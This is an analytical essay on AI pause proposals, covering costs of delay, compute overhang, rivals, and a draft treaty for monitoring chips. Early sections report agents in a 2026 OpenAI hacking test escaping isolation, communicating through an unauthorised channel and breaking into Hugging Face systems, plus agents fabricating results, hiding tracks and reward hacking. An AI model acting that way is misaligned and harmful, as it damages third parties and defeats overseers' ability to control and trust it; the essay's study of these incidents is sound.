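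Faster progress in capabilities opens a gap with safety only if safety work doesn't speed up as much, and AI helps with safety too. OpenAI, for example, uses automated monitors to read its models' reasoning, and models to attack its own defences. Nobody has a good measure of progress in safety, so the two rates can't be compared directly. The best available evidence is a record of failures. In May 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a count of 44 incidents in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some agents fabricated results or tried to cover their tracks. It's hard to tell whether 44 is a lot without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted.

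The best-documented failure came two months later. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the restrictions, shared information through an unauthorised channel, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human had directed them to. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

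The agents were trying to pass their test, which contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Some wrote that the hacking was unethical and refused to take part, so their training had not failed completely.

Parts of OpenAI's account suggest that safety is lagging. Training rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the main model responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. People were also slow to understand what was happening. An OpenAI team noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the company did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, nine days after they first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging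 Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic's and Meta's models had also hacked real systems during tests.

Other parts are more reassuring. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* attributes the incident to missing safeguards and finds no sign that rogue agents are about to take over. OpenAI's later tests partly support this. Giving models the instructions and controls that ordinary ChatGPT users get could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but that comparison is flattering because the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident.

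If developers mostly fail to apply safeguards they already have, as was probably the case in the July incident, a law requiring those safeguards could close much of the gap without slowing anyone down. That is less reassuring about the future, because safeguards limit what a model that has learned to cheat can do without removing its tendency to cheat. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that he feared a more capable group of agents, just as badly behaved, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Readers can check this by September 2027.

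On this evidence, developers are running agents before they know how the agents will behave, and can take weeks to find out. That supports the first premise as a description of 2026. It is much less certain whether the gap is widening.

### What would people do with the time?

When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause in September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked "Pause to do what?" and argued that a halt could make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Amodei had long felt the same way about the 2023 letter. He wrote that studying misbehaviour in the models of that time was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, because they couldn't act coherently as agents or significantly deceive anyone. He thinks current models are a gold mine for this research, and that an extra year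 or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

The Hugging Face incident supports his point about the value of current models. OpenAI learned from it that agents with different tasks may adopt each other's goals, which researchers could hardly have observed in 2023. But he underrates what people could have done then. OpenAI traces the cheating to an old problem called reward hacking, where a system earns its reward without doing the task as intended, and illustrates it with a boat-racing program from about a decade ago. After the incident, the company also wrote rules that it could have written without a 2026 model. They make clearer who can stop a run and, for the most severe alerts, require staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

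Different kinds of safety work need different things:

| Work | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|
| Isolating test systems, monitoring agents, planning for emergencies | Engineers' time |
| Passing laws, training inspectors, negotiating treaties | Calendar time |
| Finding out why current models cheat, and training them not to | Time, compute and current models |
| Checking that a remedy still works on a more capable model | The more capable model |
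| Having AI do safety research | Stronger models that people can trust |

OpenAI has tried a small version of a pause. After the incident, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and safety, and attacked its own research systems to find their weaknesses. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested remedies on smaller runs. Most of this work was engineering that didn't require a stronger model. A halt on all training would have made the pause less useful, because OpenAI needed the smaller runs to learn whether the remedies worked.

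Testing remedies on stronger models is the hardest part to do during a pause. A method that keeps today's agents honest might fail on agents that are better at recognising tests. According to Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation raised a similar objection to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, asking how anyone could prove that superintelligence is safe without first building it. He concluded that governments would have to set up an official project to build it, which he considered the worst possible way to do so. The objection is serious for any rule that demands proof of safety for a system nobody is allowed to build. It is weaker against limits that rise in steps, because developers could study each model before training a slightly more capable one.

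AI might do much of the safety research, and stronger models would do it faster, which is a reason not to pause too early. However, a model that cheats on tasks with clear right answers may also cheat on safety research, where people often have no answer to check against. People would need time to check the results, however quickly the AI produced them.

People disagree about how much time would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. Two of his colleagues have suggested spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). American developers might be able to slow down for one or two years without losing their lead over China, but they would need China's cooperation to slow down for ten.

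The proposed measures would gain far less than either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland added this rule to a forecasting model, assuming it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
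|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians with a wide spread, but the longer waiting period yields only about 15 to 40 percent of the year or two that Amodei wants. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would gain only two or three days, which fits with the small share of compute that final training runs use.

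Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. OpenAI took 37 days to publish its account of the July incident after discovering its own role, so two weeks seems short for investigating a serious incident. The rule would also have allowed the tests in which the incident happened, because it covers only using a model to improve later models.

A few extra months would clearly be useful, since developers have many known weaknesses to fix. The case for several years is weaker because it depends on researchers being able to keep learning from models whose abilities stay fixed, which nobody has tried for long. In Gan's model, later months of delay are also less valuable than early ones.

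### The proposals side by side

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the supporters of the 2025 superintelligence statement, according to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to a bill against new data centres. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit campaign group ControlAI, had already called for a worldwide ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

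In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Sanders (2026) demanded an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar then introduced a bill to that effect and summarised its terms in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What it limits | What ends the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 superintelligence statement | Everyone, with no enforcer named | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
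| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | No limit to end |
| Sanders and Casar | Any person or company under US law | Advanced AI, temporarily; superintelligence, permanently | For advanced AI, a working regulator with clear rules; for superintelligence, nothing |
| Miotti | Countries that join a treaty | Superintelligence | Only a change to the treaty |
| Amodei | Anthropic, then developers in democracies, then other countries if possible | The rate of progress | Each waiting period expires unless an agency extends it |
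| Lifland | The US, then China by agreement | AI research and development | High confidence in how to build AI safely, or China's refusal to agree |

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, in case the world needs them. This is less than a call to slow down, though people often cite it as one. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that it is not a call to stop. The statement also puts the first premise cautiously, citing "a real risk" that capabilities will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control them, so one can sign it without believing that the gap already exists.

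The Sanders–Casar bill is the most severe of these proposals, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Sanders describes superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human that can operate beyond human control. The bill's summary uses a much looser definition, which includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A court might well decide that some models already on sale qualify. The permanent ban would then apply to much of what the temporary pause was meant to cover, and a regulator could not lift it.

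In September, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders was still pressing for it in early December, when he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

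Miotti has a narrower target, superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence* describes as AI that can outsmart and overpower humans. He argues that no country has an interest in building something that could wipe out humanity. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes the same point and suggests that Britain prohibit superintelligence at home first and then recruit other states. In September, Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) urged governments to act before another warning shot. A ban like this would leave ordinary AI products alone, which should make it easier to win support for. But developers can't know in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, so regulators would probably also need to set a limit below that point, to leave a margin for error.

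Amodei's plan has three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Bank supervisors sometimes have similar access to banks. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators inside the company let others check its promises without slowing it down. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators.

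The second step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. The third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. By late November he had added an outline for legislation, including the waiting period, around the time OpenAI's leaders proposed their own capability limits. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that people can build it safely.

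Much of the argument depends on that last belief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Lifland would stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race anyway. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, describes a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. The comparison is fair if nobody can tell where the edge is. Amodei expects a slower pace to make the dangers easier to see, but the eight weeks that OpenAI took to understand its own agents support Häggström's view.

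### Who has a commercial interest?

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several of Anthropic's founders. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. These companies could profit from a common limit. It would protect whoever was ahead when it began, and small rivals would find it hardest to pay for outside evaluators and safety tests. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage. Warnings about a product's immense power can also impress investors.

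Still, a limit on speed would also slow the growth that these companies need to pay their bills. Their self-interest doesn't show that they are wrong or insincere, since in Gan's model both a sincere executive and a purely selfish one would ask for a common rule. The July statement committed nobody to anything, so they gave up little by signing it.

Some employees have taken positions that suit their employers less. Cappelletti reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Scholz, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Supporting a law that could shut down their employer is better evidence of sincerity than supporting more research into brakes, though it doesn't show how many colleagues agree. Campaigners such as Miotti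 have no AI products to protect, but their organisations exist to warn of this danger, so it would be awkward for the campaigners to conclude that it was small.

### Building the brakes

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, argues that society should now build the ability to slow AI development and decide later how much to use it. He says that safe development depends on progress in safety methods, the ability to evaluate risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it. Safety work takes time even if AI does most of it. So if there are realistic scenarios in which humanity survives only by slowing down, a society without capability restraint has in effect chosen to die in them.

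A mechanism for pausing later is easier to defend than an immediate pause, since it requires only a realistic chance that capabilities will outrun safety. Someone who thinks the Hugging Face incident was mere carelessness could accept it, and so could Anthropic, which called for a global pause mechanism in June even though its chief executive opposes pausing. But such a mechanism helps only if somebody sees the danger in time, and OpenAI missed the early signs. People who doubt that companies will do better next time have a reason to want some slowing before the evidence is conclusive.

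Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably already be restraining AI a good deal, but he has doubts about what ours can manage. Governments have some control over compute because advanced chips come from a very specific supply chain, but algorithmic research is much harder to monitor. As algorithms improve, any chips that escape a pause agreement become more dangerous, so a halt between countries that distrust each other may not last long.

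He also distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops progress, from "green-lighting", which approves the next step once it is safe enough. An international body would have trouble approving new models unless its members shared algorithms and other secrets, which few governments or companies would want to do. Negotiators could agree on a halt first and design the approval process later, but if the halt held only briefly, they would have to do so quickly. He worries most that an arrangement strong enough to both enforce a halt and approve new models would concentrate power over AI in very few hands, or that a badly designed one would give an advantage to authoritarian states.

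## What could a pause cost, and how could it backfire?

Critics have objections to a pause besides the concentration of power, and most of them apply only to certain kinds of pause.

| Objection | Pauses it applies to |
|---|---|
| AI's benefits arrive later | All |
| Cheating and finding ways round the limit become more profitable | All, and more so the longer they last |
| Safety researchers get no stronger models to study | All halts on training, but mainly early or long ones |
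| Compute builds up, and progress jumps afterwards | Those that leave chip production alone and end suddenly |
| Careless developers or countries catch up | Those that leave out a serious rival |
| The halt becomes permanent or needs oppressive policing | Mainly long, worldwide ones |
| The halt wastes public patience, or comes too late to hold | Badly timed ones |

### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might save many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. On those figures, launching it now gives people more expected years of life than never launching it, even if the chance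 that it kills everyone is 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years. But a pause delays the launch, so the useful comparison is between launching this year and launching next year.

Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. It then gives the average person 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120, expected years of life. If everyone waits a year while safety work lowers the risk to p, the expected years are

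0.99 + 0.975 × (1 − p) × 1,400

The 0.99 is how much of the coming year the average person lives through, and 0.975 is the chance of surviving it. The two options are equal when p is 18 percent. So a year's delay pays for itself if it takes at least 2 percentage points off the risk. The same calculation for other starting risks gives:

| Risk if launched now | Risk a year later at which delay breaks even | Cut needed |
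|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7% | 2.3 points |
| 20% | 18.0% | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 48.8% | 1.2 points |
| 75% | 74.4% | 0.6 points |

If the starting risk is below about 2.4 percent, even removing it entirely would not justify waiting a year.

These thresholds are probably too high. In the model, everyone has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, but the actual rate is about 0.8 percent, or 170,000 deaths a day. Using the actual rate lowers the cut in risk needed to justify delay from 2 points to about half a point when the starting risk is 20 percent. The thresholds also depend on the new medicine working and reaching everyone at once. In Gan's main case, a common rule that delays arrival by a year lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent, about 50 times the cut needed. Gan's numbers are also illustrative, but at that level of danger, delay would be worthwhile unless a year of safety work were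 almost useless. At a starting risk of 5 percent, on Bostrom's assumptions, that year would have to remove nearly half of the danger.

Bostrom also derives the best length of delay when safety work removes a steady fraction of the remaining risk each year:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk today, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk shrinks. The formula gives these delays:

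| Risk today | Safety work removes 10% of the risk a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only if the danger is high and safety work progresses, but slowly. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI, which can do most intellectual work as well as people) but before they release it widely, because researchers could then study the actual system. He therefore favours "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI is built and then pausing for months or a few years before wide release.

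The argument so far counts only people alive today. Bostrom wrote in the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he would not endorse that view all things considered. Counting future generations can justify far longer delays, because extinction would prevent them from ever living. Even if only people alive today count, medical researchers could keep using existing models during a halt on training. Bostrom also accepts that waiting much longer could be best if anti-ageing treatments arrived without AGI.

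In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. He values a year of life in the US at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction, the expected loss equals 6 percent of a year's consumption. That is less than the growth, so society should continue with AI. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent and society should stop at once.

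As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and survival matters more. Jones measures how quickly this happens with a number called risk aversion. If risk aversion is 1, society should run the AI that carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If it is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. In a second version of the model, society takes the extinction risk only once, at the start. With risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk is then 4.9 percent, and even infinite wealth raises it only to 7.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the highest acceptable risk rises to 29 percent. In both Bostrom's and Jones's models, the best reason to hurry is that AI could improve medicine.

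Jones leaves out the possibility that delay makes AI safer, but his figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of delay. A year of 2 percent growth instead of 10 leaves people about 8 percent poorer at every later date. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, reducing extinction risk by about 1.3 percentage points would make up for that loss. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses, and in results from corrected 2025 code, some pause is optimal in certain cases.

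### A jump when the pause ends

If chip factories keep running during a pause, developers can start much larger training runs on the day it ends. People who study AI risk call this build-up of compute an overhang. Without a pause, developers would have reached the same amount of compute in smaller steps, with time to study each new model.

In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, and if growth is steady, total capacity doubles at the same rate. Over a 12-month pause, the total grows by a factor of 2^(12/6), or 4, at Gan's rate and 2^(12/9), or about 2.5, at Epoch AI's. The table also includes two kinds of limit on chips.

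| During a one-year pause | Doubling every six months | Doubling every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production keeps growing | 4 times the compute | 2.5 times |
| Chip production stays at its starting rate | 2.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Developers get no new chips | No increase | No increase |

At the old rate of 70-fold per GPT generation, a fourfold jump in compute is roughly a third of a generation. Research matters nearly as much as new chips, because if better methods keep cutting compute requirements to a third each year, a year of research makes the fourfold jump equivalent to a twelvefold one. Even with no new chips, that research would be equivalent to a threefold jump. Holden Karnofsky's ideal pause in *We're not ready* would stop both work on more capable AI and the building of more hardware.

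There is little historical evidence that a pause would be followed by a big jump in progress. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a trend that stopped for outside reasons and then caught up. The closest match was the land speed record, which barely moved from 1939 to 1963 and then rose quickly for two years, after jet engines developed for wartime aircraft became available to private buyers. Even then, the record did not quite return to its old trend. Heninger suggests that a ban drives away investors and talent, and that governments rarely lift bans completely. A ban on AI would also reduce demand for AI chips. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* likewise predicts that a pause would slow investment in everything AI needs.

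A commenter on that post replied that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute after three years of better chips, which assumes a fourfold improvement every year. At the 1.5-fold rate in *From AGI to ASI*, it would buy about 3.4 times as much. The commenter still has a point, because a pause limited to training would let companies keep buying chips to run existing models. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that the effect depends heavily on whether a limit ends suddenly or gradually. A regulator could raise the permitted compute in steps, so that training compute would grow gradually instead of jumping.

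### Careless rivals

If only careful developers stop, the others can win their customers, hire their staff and eventually overtake them. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would join laboratories in countries without a pause, either by moving there or by working remotely, and that governments there would encourage them in order to get ahead. Bostrom points out that a pause exempting national security could also move AI work from companies to the military, where there would be less openness and perhaps less competent safety research.

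This is a strong objection to a long pause by one company or country. In Gan's model, though, a developer that stops alone still achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to work on safety, since no regulator has to enforce it and it ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months at most.

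The US has a larger lead over China in hardware. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers* found that in 2025 the US had about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset and China had 15 percent. If American compute stood still while China's doubled every nine months, China would need about 21 months to close that fivefold gap. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. China could catch up in models much sooner than in hardware, because methods spread more easily than chips, so 21 months is an optimistic estimate of how long the US could pause without losing its lead.

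The objection is much weaker if China stops too. Bostrom thinks the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. Xi Jinping has said in a speech that AI must be "secure and controllable", which suggests some interest but doesn't commit China to a pause.

### A halt without an end

Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end. Governments might ban it outright or keep extending a temporary halt. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, became part of a complete phase-out. Regulators could also set standards that hardly anyone can meet. Barnett thinks AI is especially vulnerable to this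 because a dangerous model might hide its intentions and nobody knows how to prove that a new one is safe.

Research pauses don't always become permanent. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, although Heninger notes that rules stricter than those in place before it replaced it. An overhang, in which AI progress jumps after a pause, can occur only if the pause ends, so critics can't count the full harm of both an overhang and a permanent halt against the same pause.

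Barnett also worries about enforcing a ban. He estimated in 2023 that the computation for a human-level AI might eventually cost only about $1 million, and argued that one country could become immensely rich by breaking a ban. If an international ban made chips 11 times as expensive, falling hardware prices would cancel the increase in about a decade. Methods that became three times as efficient each year would cancel it in little more than two years. Governments would then have to police small experiments and the publication of ideas, perhaps in countries that never agreed to the ban. Barnett concludes that a halt of more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state.

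One commenter replied that people and governments would abandon the pause before they accepted totalitarianism, so a pause would add little to that risk. Barnett answered that about 26 percent of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. Another critic, responding to Belrose, argued that the world has mostly contained nuclear weapons without a global dictatorship. That reply is fair for the next few years, when dangerous training runs should still need large data centres, but it gets weaker over decades because AI has become cheaper to make each year in a way that bombs haven't. Barnett was unsure about a brief pause and opposed only a long one, partly because GPT-4's good behaviour made him optimistic. He was more sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance and licences for powerful systems.

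### Safety research without new models

Belrose argues that safety researchers make progress by trying an idea on a real system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. Before GPT-3 they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and in her view most of their theories produced little of value. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to studying GPT-4, and she found it hard to imagine how that model could be substantially better aligned (that is, try harder to do what its operators want).

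Events in 2026 support part of this, since nobody could have watched GPT-4 do what OpenAI's agents did in July. But one of Belrose's reasons for optimism has held up badly. She expected training to weaken any secret plotting by the model, because training adjusts every part of a model towards whatever scores well, and plotting would not improve the score. In OpenAI's training, cheating did improve the score, so training made it more common.

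A pause now would leave researchers with plenty of misbehaviour to study, and most proposals would also allow experiments on models below the limit. Belrose's objection is therefore much weaker against a pause of a year or two in 2027 than it was against one in 2023, but it would get stronger again as researchers ran out of things to learn from those models.

A commenter on *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post from August 2026, asks whether two to five years of experiments on GPT-4o alone could have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If they couldn't have, the commenter sees almost no hope of aligning superintelligence on the first attempt, with or without a pause. Based on OpenAI's account, earlier work might well have limited the damage, but it probably wouldn't have revealed that agents can adopt each other's goals.

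### Too early or too late

Bostrom warns that people may conclude that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one when it matters. He also fears that if nobody heeds calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, those who made them will lose credibility. So far they haven't lost it. The laboratories ignored the 2023 letter and no disaster followed, yet three years later more than a thousand of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

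Waiting to pause until AI reaches human level has its own problems. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) argues that such a system would be worth so much money that companies would lobby fiercely against a pause. It could also speed up work on capabilities, probably more than work on safety, because capabilities are easier to measure. Research that now takes a team of PhDs might then take one person in a garage, whom inspectors would struggle to find. Dickens also doubts that a developer would judge the danger honestly when stopping meant a certain loss and continuing only a possible one. He concedes that if AI takes people's jobs, public anger might make a pause easier.

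Bostrom and Dickens could both be right. If so, a pause would be hardest to get when we could learn the most from it. That is a reason to start early on building the ability to pause, as Carlsmith proposes, and save most of the pause itself for later. Dickens thinks there may be little time left to choose, since AI might reach human level before governments are ready to act.

### What a pause would reward

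*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation that made its writer, who had supported a pause, more wary of one. The other main participant, known as antra, works with the AI research group Anima Labs. According to antra, few outsiders now look for radically more efficient ways to build AI because they expect the frontier developers to find them first. Under a pause, the leaders would stop advancing, and anyone who found a way to do more with less compute could catch up. Money and talent would therefore move into efficiency research, some of it secret.

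AI is also more useful in secret than nuclear weapons are. A country gets most of a bomb's value by letting its enemies know about it, whereas the owner of a hidden AI model can use it straight away. For these reasons, antra doubts that a ban on training could last more than three or four years before somebody broke it. The post's writer still wants a pause as an option, and suggests drafting the rules before the next serious incident, since politicians acting in a panic may write bad ones.

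Commenters replied that nobody can hide a multi-gigawatt data centre, and one guessed that governments could track about 100 times as much compute as they would miss. Antra answered that efficiency research needs only megawatts. Neither side offered data, but their claims are compatible. If a hidden developer had a hundredth of a leader's compute and its methods improved threefold a year, it would need about four years to match what the leader had when the pause began. Its methods might improve more slowly because large experiments are difficult to run in secret, or faster if open research continued and it could read the results. On those numbers, limiting compute could be enough for a pause of a year or two, but a ten-year pause would also have to restrain research.

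## Could a pause be enforced?

Rivals will keep to a pause only if they can check on each other. That takes a limit that inspectors can measure, a decent chance of catching anyone who breaks it, and a response quick enough to matter. Most detailed plans limit computing power because the chips that train frontier models are expensive physical objects from a handful of factories, while people can copy algorithms and data in secret.

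Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, turned this idea into a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to hold off superintelligence for as long as safety requires, possibly decades. By their account, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Two or three firms dominate the fast memory that the chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Frontier training also takes thousands of chips at once, and a building that holds so many is hard to hide because of its size and power use. China has the beginnings of its own supply chain, so these bottlenecks may not last.

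### What the draft treaty would limit

The draft sorts training runs by the total arithmetic they use.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer submits its code and data first, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| More than 10^24 | Ban |
| More than 10^23, in further training of a model older than the treaty | Ban |

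DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could legally train another like it under the draft. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that were already above the limit. Many of these are free to download, so the draft has a separate rule against retraining them heavily. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low limit to leave a margin for error.

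A second limit, on the chips themselves, would require any group more powerful than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia chip for AI) to be kept in a registered and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. An unregistered cluster of that size would therefore reach the lower threshold of 10^22 operations in a week, but would need two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

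### How inspectors would notice a breach

Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters and move them into declared sites. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making chips.

The largest sites would be the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find, so enforcing the 16-chip rule would depend heavily on sales records and informants. The draft would void any confidentiality agreement that stopped a whistleblower from reporting a breach, and offer asylum to the whistleblower's family.

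Inspectors also have to know what a chip is doing. They could watch it through tamper-proof cameras, measure the site's power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the jobs that the operator declared. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so slow connections would let a company run models for customers but not train them. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

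These methods are at very different stages:

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Registering the largest data centres | Possible in days or weeks, once governments agree |
| Inspectors, cameras and power meters on site | Routine in nuclear inspection, but AI data centres need new procedures |
| Finding small clusters | Uncertain, and harder the smaller they are |
| Checks built into the chips | Weak versions within months, secure ones in two to five years |

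The figures for built-in checks come from a 2024 study. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025, so they thought secure chips were still two to five years away, which would mean between late 2027 and late 2030. A pause that began now would therefore depend on people checking data centres in person.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) relies more on the hardware. Its "pause button" would combine legal controls on chip sales and production with a worldwide register of chips, identity checks on buyers, and limits built into the chips themselves. Some chips would be unable to exceed a set amount of arithmetic or connect to a large cluster, and others would need a licence to keep working. These limits would prevent breaches instead of only detecting them, and would require fewer foreign inspectors. But Al Ramiah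 and colleagues acknowledge that several of the hardware mechanisms aren't ready to deploy. Existing chips don't have them, so the button would have little effect on those chips unless owners handed them over for refitting.

### What happens after a breach

Under the draft treaty, a country that suspects another must first ask for an explanation, due within five days. It can then request a surprise inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours. If the treaty's executive council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may sabotage, seize or bomb the offending data centre, and the others promise not to retaliate. Each government would also punish offenders within its own borders.

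The council is the weak point, because it would act only by consensus and its only members at first would be the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. A veto would look like an admission of cheating, and each country could still monitor the other with its own spies and satellites. But the formal penalties would work mainly against other countries. The two leading powers would comply for fear that the other would attack their data centres or resume the race.

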